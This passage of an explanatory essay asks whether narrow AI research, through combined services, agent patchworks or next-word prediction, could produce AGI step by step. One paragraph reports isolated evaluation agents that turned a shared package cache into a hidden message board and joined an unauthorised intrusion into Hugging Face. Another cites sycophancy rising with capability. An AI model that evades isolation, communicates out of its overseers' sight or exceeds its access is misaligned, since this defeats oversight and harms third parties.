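# Could Narrow AI Research Produce Artificial General Intelligence Step by Step?

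## What narrow, general and incremental mean here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, most of the cognitive tasks that people can. Some definitions are much stricter than this one, and others are looser. A narrow AI system is competent only at a limited set of tasks, such as playing chess or spotting tumours on a scan, and people have to rework it before it can do others. For decades, most AI research aimed at narrow systems. The question is whether such research could still produce AGI incrementally, perhaps without anyone intending it. People have long disagreed about this, partly over facts and partly because "general" has at least two meanings and "incrementally" has at least three.

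### How "narrow" and "general" became opposites

General intelligence was the first aim of AI research. John McCarthy launched the Dartmouth summer project on artificial intelligence in 1955 to study how machines might simulate human intelligence, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, a jasmi.news newsletter essay on the history of the term "AGI". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 Marvin Minsky, another early researcher, predicted that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

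The programs of the period fell well short of that. The General Problem Solver broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle them. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits. But as Pennachin and Goertzel point out in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, it learned nothing from solving them, and its rigid procedure limited the problems it could take on. Doug Lenat began Cyc in the mid-1980s as an attempt to write down all of human common sense in formal logic, with trained staff typing it in. The project produced a useful database, but Pennachin and Goertzel judge that it soon drifted away from general intelligence.

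By then, mainstream researchers had begun to turn to problems in single domains. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that the computer scientist Pei Wang still updates, dates this change to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to the difficulty of the general problem. The change was commercially successful. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes a 2005 Forbes essay in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil listed what such software already did: it routed e-mails and phone calls, diagnosed heart disease and landed aeroplanes. Kurzweil called this "narrow" AI, machine intelligence that equals or exceeds people at specific tasks, as opposed to "strong" AI, which would have the full range of human intelligence.

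Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the term "advanced artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud applied it to systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation. Few people noticed the term. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial, and Shane Legg (later a co-founder of DeepMind) suggested "artificial general intelligence" instead. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* hearing of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Goertzel objected to the existing term "strong AI" because its natural antonym, "weak AI", is an odd label for a chess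 champion like IBM's Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds.

Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* came out in November 2006, and about 40 researchers attended a workshop the same year. Wang explains that the group started its own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009 because the mainstream did not share its outlook.

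The terms "narrow" and "general" have never been quite neutral. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that "AGI" caught on among people who thought projects like Deep Blue had lost sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, heard it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. There was also a substantive claim behind the label. Pennachin and Goertzel granted that solving subproblems one by one contributes something to general intelligence, but thought it contributes much less than most researchers assumed, because the best way to build a faculty in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind.

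### Narrow goals, narrow products, general methods

Almost every system in this dispute is a machine-learning model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions. Training means adjusting those numbers a little at a time until the model's outputs score better on some measure.

Training methods differ in where the score comes from. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a 2021 report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, describes the main ones. In supervised learning, people label examples (this scan shows a tumour, that one doesn't) and training pushes the model towards reproducing the labels. In self-supervised learning, nobody has to label anything because the answer is already in the data. The best-known case is next-word prediction, where the original text contains the missing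 word. Given "I really enjoyed reading your", a model should put more probability on "book" than on "bicycle". Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model takes actions, often in a simulated environment, and receives a numerical reward. Training then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that fits an already trained model to a particular job.

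DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined supervised learning, reinforcement learning and a search through possible lines of play. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four games out of five, but it could only play Go. Its successors needed far fewer human games to learn from, and eventually did not need the rules in advance, yet each trained player could still play only its own game. AI100 concludes that the method was general even though the player it produced was not.

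"Narrow" can describe a project's goal, its method or its finished product. These need not match, which matters for whether narrow research could lead to AGI. AlphaGo had a narrow goal and was a narrow product, but other researchers could apply its method to other problems. Similarly, Bryson told Scientific American that some goals AGI enthusiasts looked down on, such as getting computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence. A narrow training goal could also lead to a broad product. In 2021, AI100 classed all state-of-the-art AI applications as narrow, but researchers now disagree about whether their successors are.

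### Two meanings of "general"

Breadth is how many different kinds of task a system can already do. Learning efficiency is how little experience a system needs to become good at a new task.

A smartphone full of apps has plenty of the first and none of the second. It plays chess, translates menus, plans routes and recognises songs. Show it a new card game, though, and it will never play a hand until a programmer writes another app. (A toddler is roughly the reverse case.)

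From the beginning, "general" has meant either breadth or the ability to learn. Gubrud's definition is about breadth, requiring that the machine can replace a brain in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the Goertzel and Pennachin book, uses the other meaning, "the ability to learn anything". Later definitions divide the same way. Two of them measure breadth: OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Wang and Goertzel emphasized learning, writing in 2007 that an AGI need not be able to solve every problem but needs the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience".

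Most current definitions of AGI are limited to "cognitive" tasks, a restriction that was added later. Mitchell told Scientific American that once it became clear how badly robots cope with laundry and doorknobs, definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks and came to cover what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to turn the idea into mathematics. In words, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which jasmi.news quotes. As a formula:

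$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, defined as the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has seen so far. $\mu$ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards, such as a maze, a game of chess or a market. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at one. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ therefore halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. The sign $\sum$ means adding up the weighted rewards over every environment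 in $E$, and the total, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

No one can calculate this number exactly, because no program can find $K(\mu)$ for every environment. $K$ also depends on the programming language (the "reference machine") used to write the descriptions. jasmi.news reports that in 2023 Legg gave this dependence as a reason for comparing AI systems with people after all, because he saw humans as the most natural reference machine for judging how complex a task is.

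The formula captures breadth more than learning efficiency. Slow learning does lower an agent's score, since the reward it fails to collect while learning is missing from $V$. But the formula doesn't penalize knowledge that the designers put in beforehand. An agent with hand-written instructions for many simple environments, which carry most of the weight, could score well without learning at all.

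The AI researcher François Chollet closes that gap by separating skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skill across some scope of tasks. Measuring that efficiency requires accounting for the system's priors (what it had built in at the start), its experience (how much it practised) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the new tasks differ from those it practised on). If two programs with equal built-in knowledge reach the same chess rating, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, they have the same skill, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Chollet argues that memorisation can be enough for ordinary tasks, so he built the ARC-AGI tests from unusual visual puzzles that are easy for people and absent from the training data. The jasmi.news essay is sympathetic but doubts that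 this is a better test of AGI, since most jobs also require agency, dealing with other people and adapting to change.

What counts as progress toward AGI depends on whether "general" means breadth or learning efficiency. If a company adds a thousand specialised programs to its catalogue, the catalogue's breadth grows but its learning efficiency doesn't change. That counts as progress only if "general" means breadth, so two people can agree on every fact about the programs and still disagree about whether AGI is closer.

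Under either meaning, generality is a matter of degree. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, and Pennachin and Goertzel describe human intelligence as "not all that general" because people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. The psychologist Alison Gopnik went further, telling Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because different abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for instance, learn fast but plan badly. If generality comes in degrees, it at least makes sense to talk of approaching it by steps, though narrow research may or may not take those steps.

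### Three meanings of "incrementally"

Calling the route to AGI incremental can mean that it is gradual, unaimed or visible. On a gradual route, abilities grow in small steps, and no single step takes systems from minor to transformative. On an unaimed route, the people taking the steps are trying to build something other than AGI, such as a better translator or coding tool. On a visible route, people can see the steps as they happen. Any of the three can hold without the other two, though in ordinary talk people tend to combine them and picture engineers improving products in public until the products amount to AGI.

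Suppose a secret laboratory sets out to build AGI and improves its system slightly every week. Its progress is gradual, but it is deliberate and hidden from outsiders. Now suppose a firm trains ever larger models to forecast the weather, and the largest suddenly acquires broad reasoning ability, but the staff check only the forecasts. That route is unaimed, but it is neither gradual nor visible. Finally, suppose an openly declared AGI project gets nowhere for years, then succeeds in one training run while observers watch the test results come in. That route is visible, but it is deliberate and sudden.

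Evidence for one meaning is therefore not evidence for the others. A smooth rise in test scores helps show whether progress is gradual, but not what the researchers were aiming for. Smooth progress is also visible only if someone chooses tests that measure the abilities that matter, runs them and publishes the scores.

### The jump to AGI and the rise after it

People who argue about sudden progress in AI often confuse two events that Garfinkel (2020) distinguished in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*. "Sudden emergence" is the hypothesis that AI systems will remain mostly inconsequential for a long time and that a jump will then bring extremely capable ones. The "explosive aftermath" is a very rapid further rise in ability once AGI exists. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* paraphrases the first as a discontinuity *to* AGI rather than *from* it, and attributes part of the confusion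 to people using the phrase "hard takeoff" for both.

How gradually AGI arrives is independent of how fast it improves afterwards. AGI might emerge over twenty years of small improvements and then improve itself extremely fast, or it might appear overnight and stay at about the same level. Gubrud's 1997 paper briefly discusses AI systems that reach human level and then help improve themselves.

Whether narrow research could produce AGI step by step is a question about how AGI first emerges. Explosive progress afterward would matter a great deal to the world, but it would not show how the first AGI came about. However, AI can speed up AI research before any system is general, and that acceleration is part of the path to AGI.

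Five views compete over how narrow research relates to that first AGI:

- Specialised systems can add up to general ability, so that a large enough collection of AI services (the engineer Eric Drexler's term for systems that each perform a bounded task and can work in combination) could do what an AGI would do without any one of them being general.
- One narrow training task, above all next-word prediction, can produce general ability, because doing it well enough takes knowledge and skills of many kinds.
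- Narrow tools that write code, design experiments or improve chips can speed up AI research until that research arrives at AGI.
- General intelligence differs in kind from narrow competence (Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis"), so better narrow systems lead mostly to more narrow systems.
- AGI could arrive suddenly, out of work that looked routine, and the people who built it could mistake it for one more harmless narrow system.

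## The view that specialised systems add up to general ability

Some people expect AGI to arise from a growing stock of specialised systems and better means of connecting them, much as an economy can produce almost anything that people know how to produce, even though no firm makes more than a small fraction of the total. The economy is a main comparison in Brian Tomasik's essay *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends*.

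Tomasik grants that general intelligence is special, because people can come to understand almost any subject by reading about it, whereas neither a rabbit nor a laptop could learn calculus by watching lectures. But Tomasik suspects that getting from a laptop's abilities to a person's takes many small steps. Inventions like aircraft and nuclear weapons rest on a few fairly simple principles of physics, so a single insight could bring a large advance. But intelligent thought, like an economy or a modern computer, comes from a very large number of parts interacting in complicated ways, so a breakthrough in one part improves the whole only a little.

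On this view, AGI is the result of automation spreading through every part of life. Some programs would drive trucks or give psychotherapy, and others would control those programs. A computer already works like this, with an operating system and a firewall supervising the office software. The brain may too, with subsystems that cooperate sometimes tightly and sometimes loosely. Tomasik offers this view as a default guess and admits that there are "no knock-down arguments on either side".

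The economy is a weaker comparison than it looks, because firms employ people, who already have general intelligence and can learn to make a new product when a market for it appears. The brain is a better comparison, since no patch of cortex is a general intelligence by itself. Tomasik's examples of progress don't quite fit the view either. Generality did increase gradually in these cases, but because a single method or model became broader, not because narrow systems were combined. DeepMind's Atari program of 2015 could learn many games, while earlier programs suited only one. In 2019 OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could summarise, translate and answer questions at a rudimentary level without special training for any of those tasks.

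### Services that can build new services

For any collection of narrow systems, someone will eventually want a task done that none of them can do. The smartphone full of apps has this problem. Drexler (2019) proposed a solution in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In Drexler's account, developers automate tasks one at a time, creating AI services such as translation and engineering design, and build broad abilities by combining focused ones. Over time, the collection of services comes ever closer to covering everything that people want done. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services".

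Developing a new service is itself a task, so developers can automate that as well. Suppose a historian wants to read an obscure shorthand that no existing service can handle. A development service would collect samples, train a model on them, test the model and add it to the collection, while people said what they wanted and checked the outcome. The new service could read that shorthand and learn nothing else, which would be fine. The ability to learn would belong to the collection. This is why Drexler equates general intelligence with the ability to develop capabilities in general, and treats learning and competence as things that different systems can have. (The same development services could speed up AI research, which is a separate route to AGI.)

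That answers the complaint that a catalogue of programs has breadth but no learning efficiency, but it moves most of the difficulty to the development service. A service that could quickly produce a competent system for any new task, from little data, would by itself meet the learning definition of AGI, and a sceptic can fairly ask why anyone should expect it to be narrow. Drexler expects a range of specialised research tools to do the job together. The tools that have come closest since 2019 are coding agents, which run on general-purpose language models.

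Drexler's services are also less narrow than the word "specialised" suggests. Each service has a bounded task, but Drexler argues that it can draw on broad knowledge of the world without losing its focus. Translating a contract well, for example, requires some knowledge of law, and Drexler notes that translation systems were already learning from open-ended collections of text. If each service gets its competence from a model trained on text about nearly everything, much of the breadth is already in the model before anyone combines the services.

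The report gives advice as well as predictions. Drexler thinks developers already build AI as services and would be wise to continue, because this approach is compatible with safety and all-purpose agents would offer no compelling value beyond what the services provide. Someone could accept this advice and still doubt that the services would ever cover every task.

### A patchwork of agents

Six years later, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind took up the idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). By then language models had become agents that could work through a task in steps, use tools such as search engines, and send messages to other programs. Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform. They think it may first appear as a network of agents, none of which could perform all those tasks alone. They call such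 a network a patchwork AGI and compare it to a research institute that takes on problems too broad for any one scholar.

The agents first have to differ in useful ways. Tomašev and colleagues expect this, partly because a cheap specialist is often good enough, and partly because developers add scaffolding to a model, meaning instructions, tools and a set order of steps. Scaffolding that suits one domain can make an agent worse at others.

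Isolated skills don't combine, so the agents also need a common way to communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol are two existing standards for this. Shared protocols let an agent find other available agents and tools and pass work to them. Routing then sends each task to the agent with the best skill or the right tool for it. When no single agent can do the whole task, an orchestrator (a program or agent) splits it up, assigns the pieces and combines the results.

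Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a report on a company's finances. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and the company's filings. Agent C, which specialises in parsing documents, extracts revenue, net income and other figures from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends using those figures and the market news. Agent A then writes a summary. The group can do financial analysis that none of the four agents can do alone.

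That is true of the four agents as described, but only because each has just some of the tools. A developer could build all four from copies of one language model, or give a single copy the search engine, the document parser and the code interpreter and let it write the report by itself. Many current systems do use copies. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes Anthropic's Claude Research, which coordinates several instances of the same Claude model, and notes that developers often hardcode the roles. The financial report illustrates how agents could divide labour, but the models behind those agents don't have to be narrow.

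A patchwork could form gradually, as agents with new skills join the network. Tomašev and colleagues think it could also form suddenly, if someone introduced an orchestrator that was better at distributing tasks and choosing tools for them. For example, suppose a task needs ten handoffs and one bad handoff ruins it. With an orchestrator that gets 90% of handoffs right, the network finishes the task about 35% of the time. With one that gets 99% right, it finishes about 90% of the time, although no agent has learned anything new. Narrow skills could therefore accumulate for years with little effect and then become useful in combination within weeks.

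In messier versions, there might be no central orchestrator, only agents that borrow or buy one another's skills. People might also do some of the narrow jobs, such as those that need hands, while the agents set the objectives. Tomašev and colleagues would count this mix of people and agents as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. The pace depends partly on how easy it is to connect and deploy agents, because the network will stay sparse if this is difficult. Since nobody would have built the whole system on purpose, people might not recognise it straight away.

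### Joining the parts

Building general intelligence from separate parts succeeds only if the parts can be made to work together. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, described most machine-learning research as the first half of an unspoken plan. Researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence, such as attention mechanisms, external memory and methods of exploration, and assume that somebody will later combine them into a thinking machine. Clune called that second half Herculean and thought it might be the hardest part of the job.

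The blocks can be combined in a great many ways, and they affect one another, so a version of one block may work well with some blocks and badly with others. A machine with dozens or hundreds of opaque learned blocks would also be very hard to debug, because nobody could tell which block to adjust when it failed. The successful efforts that Clune cites had combined roughly six to thirteen blocks. Thirteen blocks make 78 pairs that might interfere with each other, and a hundred make 4,950, not counting interactions among three or more.

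Clune also saw a social obstacle. Science rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, whereas combining all the building blocks might take a dedicated effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. He preferred to let an algorithm learn the blocks and their arrangement together, though he thought engineers working by hand still had a chance of building general AI first.

Clune had in mind the parts of a single learning machine, so the argument applies less to Drexler's services, which are finished products with clear inputs and outputs. A search service and a translation service can work together even if neither developer knows how the other's product works inside. But clear boundaries help only when the task can be divided into separate parts. Someone who negotiates a contract in two languages has to translate, bargain and judge the law at the same time.

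Commenters on the online forum LessWrong had argued over much the same problem in 2012, under a post called *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*. One thought that AGI was more likely to grow out of a working driverless car than out of an academic programme, and cited evolution, which seemed to have stacked one narrow module on top of another. Someone replied that Legoland also consists of stacked bricks, but would be hard to derive "by generalizing a 2x2 blue square".

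A critic in the thread objected that narrow designs eventually run into mathematical problems that gradual improvement can't solve. In that case, a defender replied, you add a parallel module for the new problem and a supervisory module to arbitrate between the two, much as in Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. The next reply granted that you could have modules for driving, walking, stacking small objects and playing the guitar. All would be well until somebody needed to talk to the car. Then someone would have to write a conversation module, and having the car "really doesn't make that any easier". The defenders came back to evolution, which had built human intelligence from a fish brain "with lots of modules haphazardly attached". Evolution doesn't work as engineers do, they heard in return, and it took three million years. (Fish brains are more than a hundred times older than that, so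 the reply was stronger than its author realised.)

The disagreement is about whether existing modules make new ones easier to build. If they do, each addition takes less work than the last and generality builds up. Otherwise, the thousandth module takes as much work as the first, and the supervisor has more modules to arbitrate between. The sceptic was right about driverless cars, because machines learned to converse from text and work on those cars played no part.

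Another commenter on *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* imagined an AGI that applied many techniques to each new problem, and guessed that the hard part would be balancing the modules and finding a data format that could represent all their outputs. Ordinary language now largely serves as that format, and agents from different developers can send each other instructions in English.

Edward Chang of Stanford presents a more recent version of the combination problem in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2026). Chang argues that language models already hold the patterns a general system needs but lack a layer above them that selects the relevant patterns, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, keeps track of earlier commitments, and decides when to assert, revise or refuse. As evidence that more capable models don't acquire this layer by themselves,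 Chang reports that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose with capability across OpenAI's GPT-5 models, reaching 11.4% for GPT-5.1. Chang agrees with Tomašev and colleagues that coordination turns parts into a general system. But Chang's parts are patterns inside broad models, and the proposed route to AGI builds on those models rather than on a market of specialists.

### A mass of calculators

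Even if specialised systems could be fitted together, some researchers would deny that the result was intelligent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, use the calculator to distinguish capability from intelligence. Calculators have outperformed people at arithmetic for over a century, and they contain many efficient methods. Nobody calls them intelligent, because they can't draw analogies between those methods or slightly modify one to make another.

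People can apply one principle to many kinds of problem. The inverse square law, by which an effect weakens with the square of the distance, applies to gravity, and physicists also use it by analogy in electrostatics, acoustics and electromagnetism. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less", whereas a system that needs another function for every new kind of problem does "more with more". They write that a gifted mathematician is "clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators" and is usually rather poor at calculation.

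Krakauer and colleagues thought language models had shown capability but not yet intelligence. Their objection applies even more strongly to a collection of separate services. It resembles Chollet's distinction between having skills and acquiring them efficiently, but they put more weight on what happens inside the system, which in their view should represent the world through a small number of reusable concepts.

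In *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), Daniel Kilov, a researcher at the Australian National University, replies that this standard would disqualify most human thought. Kilov begins with a 1980 experiment by Gick and Holyoak, in which participants had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without damaging the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Participants had already read a story about a general who captures a fortress by dividing an army into small groups that converge along different roads. When nobody told them the story might be relevant, only 3 of 15 people (20%) found the solution in one version of the experiment, and 35–43% did in another.

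College students did only somewhat better with mathematical problems in a 1991 study by Novick and Holyoak. They learned a method for arranging plants in a garden, then tried to apply it to problems about marching bands and packets of cookies. Even when the researchers told them which numbers matched, only 50–68% succeeded.

Expertise is also brittle. Neurologists perform poorly when they diagnose heart cases. Radiologists, who search images for a living, were no better than other people at finding Waldo. Chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. Expert bridge players found it harder than novices to adapt to arbitrary rule changes, and expert accountants struggled more than novices with a new tax law. Kilov also cites Garry Kasparov, who beat an opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess but only drew 3–3 a month later, when both players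 had computers to handle the tactics.

Kilov concludes that experts have so many specialised responses that they appear flexible. Some scientists find unifying principles, and a few do so repeatedly, but the repeat successes may be partly luck. If ten thousand people each flip a coin twenty times, about 200 of them will get fifteen or more heads. (Kilov puts the number at about ten, but the higher figure strengthens the argument.) AGI could therefore be an "archipelago of experts", with millions of modules that each excel in their own domain and share no unifying principle. Kilov argues that if brittle human expertise counts as intelligence, then so should this.

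There is good evidence that people seldom transfer ideas spontaneously. But in the same tumour study, when the experimenters told people to use the fortress story, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in another. The participants mostly had trouble noticing the analogy, and could use it once they knew it was there. A module that reads retinal scans would gain nothing from such a hint.

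The studies of experts also leave out how experts acquire their skills. A neurologist who is bad at heart cases could have trained as a cardiologist instead, with the same brain and some years of practice. In Kilov's archipelago, someone has to build each new island, or module. Kilov therefore has a reasonable case that a large enough set of modules could match what human experts do, but this is a claim about breadth. Krakauer and colleagues want something closer to learning efficiency, which the archipelago doesn't supply unless one of its islands is a development service of Drexler's kind, which would be very different from the others.

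### What happens when agents work together

How much a group gains from its members' skills depends partly on how much it loses in coordinating them. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, put both into a simple economic model. (Legg is the Shane Legg who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence".) In their example, every worker has a score for coding and a score for writing, and a team's competence is

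$$L=\frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1+1/\bar{y}_2}$$

where $\bar{y}_1$ is the team's average coding score and $\bar{y}_2$ its average writing score. This kind of average, the harmonic mean, punishes weakness in either skill. A coder with scores of 9 and 1 has a competence of only 1.8, and so does a writer with scores of 1 and 9. Put them together and they average 5 on both skills, so the pair's competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence". It is the accumulation view in miniature, and it depends on the members being different. A thousand copies of an agent that scores 3 and 3 still average 3 and 3.

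A separate quantity, coordination, governs how large a team can usefully grow. In the example, output per worker is highest when the team has

$$m^*=\frac{1.75}{1-c}-1$$

members, where $c$ is the team's average coordination score. At $c=0.75$ the best size is 6, and at 0.97 it is about 57. Once $c$ passes 1 there is no best size, because every extra member raises the output of the rest. A coordinator who scores 1 on both coding and writing would produce about 2.3 units alone, but adds about 8.4 to a balanced team of six. Tests of individual agents would rank that coordinator last. The numbers are assumptions that Imas and colleagues chose for illustration, but they think the general picture fits present AI, which is increasingly competent and still fairly poor at coordinating.

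Measurements support this, although the results depend heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams did up to 80.8% better on financial reasoning, which divides into separate parts much like the report in Tomašev and colleagues' example. They did up to 70% worse on planning problems where each step depends on the last. Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good, and errors tended to spread further when no central agent checked the work.

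Programming seems to be a hard case. In CooperBench, a Stanford test from 2026, cooperating agents did about 50% worse than one agent alone, according to the Arguing Agile podcast episode *AI is a Poor Team-Player*. Some ignored shared plans, and others promised work that they never finished. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) of the AI company Cognition reports that teams work in practice if several agents contribute ideas while the writing stays in a single thread. Swarms whose members all write in parallel still have little real use.

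Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests on newer models. The researchers gave 45 agents identical instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search for security flaws. The swarm, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The comparison favours the swarm, which processed about four times as much text and could search more widely. In the directories where the separate agents had looked, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Still, the two methods had only 12 flaws in common, and the agents in the swarm had made their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. This is the reverse of specialised systems adding up to general ability, because the agents began as identical generalists and became specialists as they worked.

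Swarms of agents did badly when they had to build one thing together. Anthropic asked several swarms to write a fantasy game each, and the games were poor whether the agents formed their own teams, had fixed roles or took orders from a chief executive. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by leaving each other's files alone. Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas. In an early version of the test, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their code branch.

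In another Anthropic experiment, researchers divided facts among four agents so that the evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong choice, and only the facts that individual agents held pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An orchestrator that splits up a task usually splits up the information too, which can make decisions less accurate, though the result for Mythos 5 suggests that this loss of accuracy can shrink a lot as models improve.

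Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have tried using a market instead of a manager to coordinate AI agents. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes agents that bid for the chance to act, gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually develop specialised roles. The researchers have applied this system, a small working version of Tomasik's comparison, to areas including mathematics, finance and hardware design.

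Agents have also organised themselves when nobody wanted them to. Imas and colleagues report that during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared cache of software packages and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the evaluators were grading them, and about 700 agents took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. The episode makes the unplanned networks that worry Tomašev and colleagues more plausible, although these agents did not form a general intelligence.

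The most impressive result from a group of agents so far is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. People did some of the coordinating. They gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to gather each group's best ideas and share them with the others.

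These agents were copies of one general model, not a collection of specialists. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise reports that they ran on a single model that the public can't use. OpenAI switched them to a further-trained version partway through. The agents differed in their instructions and in what they had found so far. In the terms of Imas and colleagues, ten thousand copies have the same skill profile as one, so the group's advantage had to come from searching more widely and sharing what it found.

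That advantage may have been modest. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown discussed the result in Patel's podcast interview *Noam Brown* (2026). According to 许's Chinese news report on the interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, Brown said that the success came mainly from a general and very capable model, and that using many agents contributed 10% at most. If Brown is right, the proof is much stronger evidence of how far one general model has come than of what narrow systems can do together, and no network of narrow systems has yet produced anything comparable.

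## The view that one narrow training task can produce general ability

The Navier–Stokes proof apparently came more from one very capable model than from teamwork, so it matters how a single model became capable of so much. Such models first learn to predict the next word of a text, which looks like a very narrow task.

People who think one narrow training task can produce general ability distinguish the training objective from the abilities needed to meet it. Suppose a farm's owner judges its manager only by the year's profit. The measure is narrow, but raising the profit takes some knowledge of soil, weather, machinery, prices and people. Similarly, a training task with a single score could produce broad ability, provided a high score requires many kinds of knowledge and training can instil them.

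### What next-word prediction rewards

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model to lower its loss:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{p_1}+\log_2\frac{1}{p_2}+\dots+\log_2\frac{1}{p_n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, $p_1$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual first token, $p_2$ is the probability that it gave to the actual second token after processing the first, and so on. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss on a single token is one bit if the model gave that token a probability of 1/2, two bits if it gave 1/4, and zero if it gave 1.

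Suppose a model is predicting the last word of "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and "Canberra" is one token. A model that has learned only that a city comes next, and that people mostly write about Sydney and Melbourne, might give "Canberra" a probability of 1/16, which is a loss of 4 bits. A model that has learned that Canberra is the capital might give it a probability of 0.9, which is a loss of 0.15 bits.

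Sums work the same way. After "48 plus 76 is", a model that can't add might spread its probability evenly over the 199 possible answers from 0 to 198, which gives a loss of 7.6 bits. A model that can add and puts 99% on "124" has a loss of about 0.01 bits. Lowering the loss on these texts therefore pushes the model towards learning both geography and arithmetic, even though the formula has no term for either.

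Memorising the answers would also lower the loss. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, which a large model could store. For numbers below 100,000, the table would need ten billion entries, but the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying stays the same length. A model of limited size therefore does better by using the method.

However, training only weakly favors learning skills that are rarely needed. If one token in a million is the answer to a sum, learning to add lowers the average loss by less than 0.00001 bits per token, and learning some more grammar might lower it by more. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that language models' accuracy at arithmetic was closely related to how often the numbers appeared in text.

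### Prediction and compression

The same formula gives the size of a compressed file. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) explains the method, called arithmetic coding. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model predicts. The sender keeps the part belonging to the actual token, then divides that part in the same way for each later token until the text ends. A receiver with the same model can recover the whole text from any number inside the final part.

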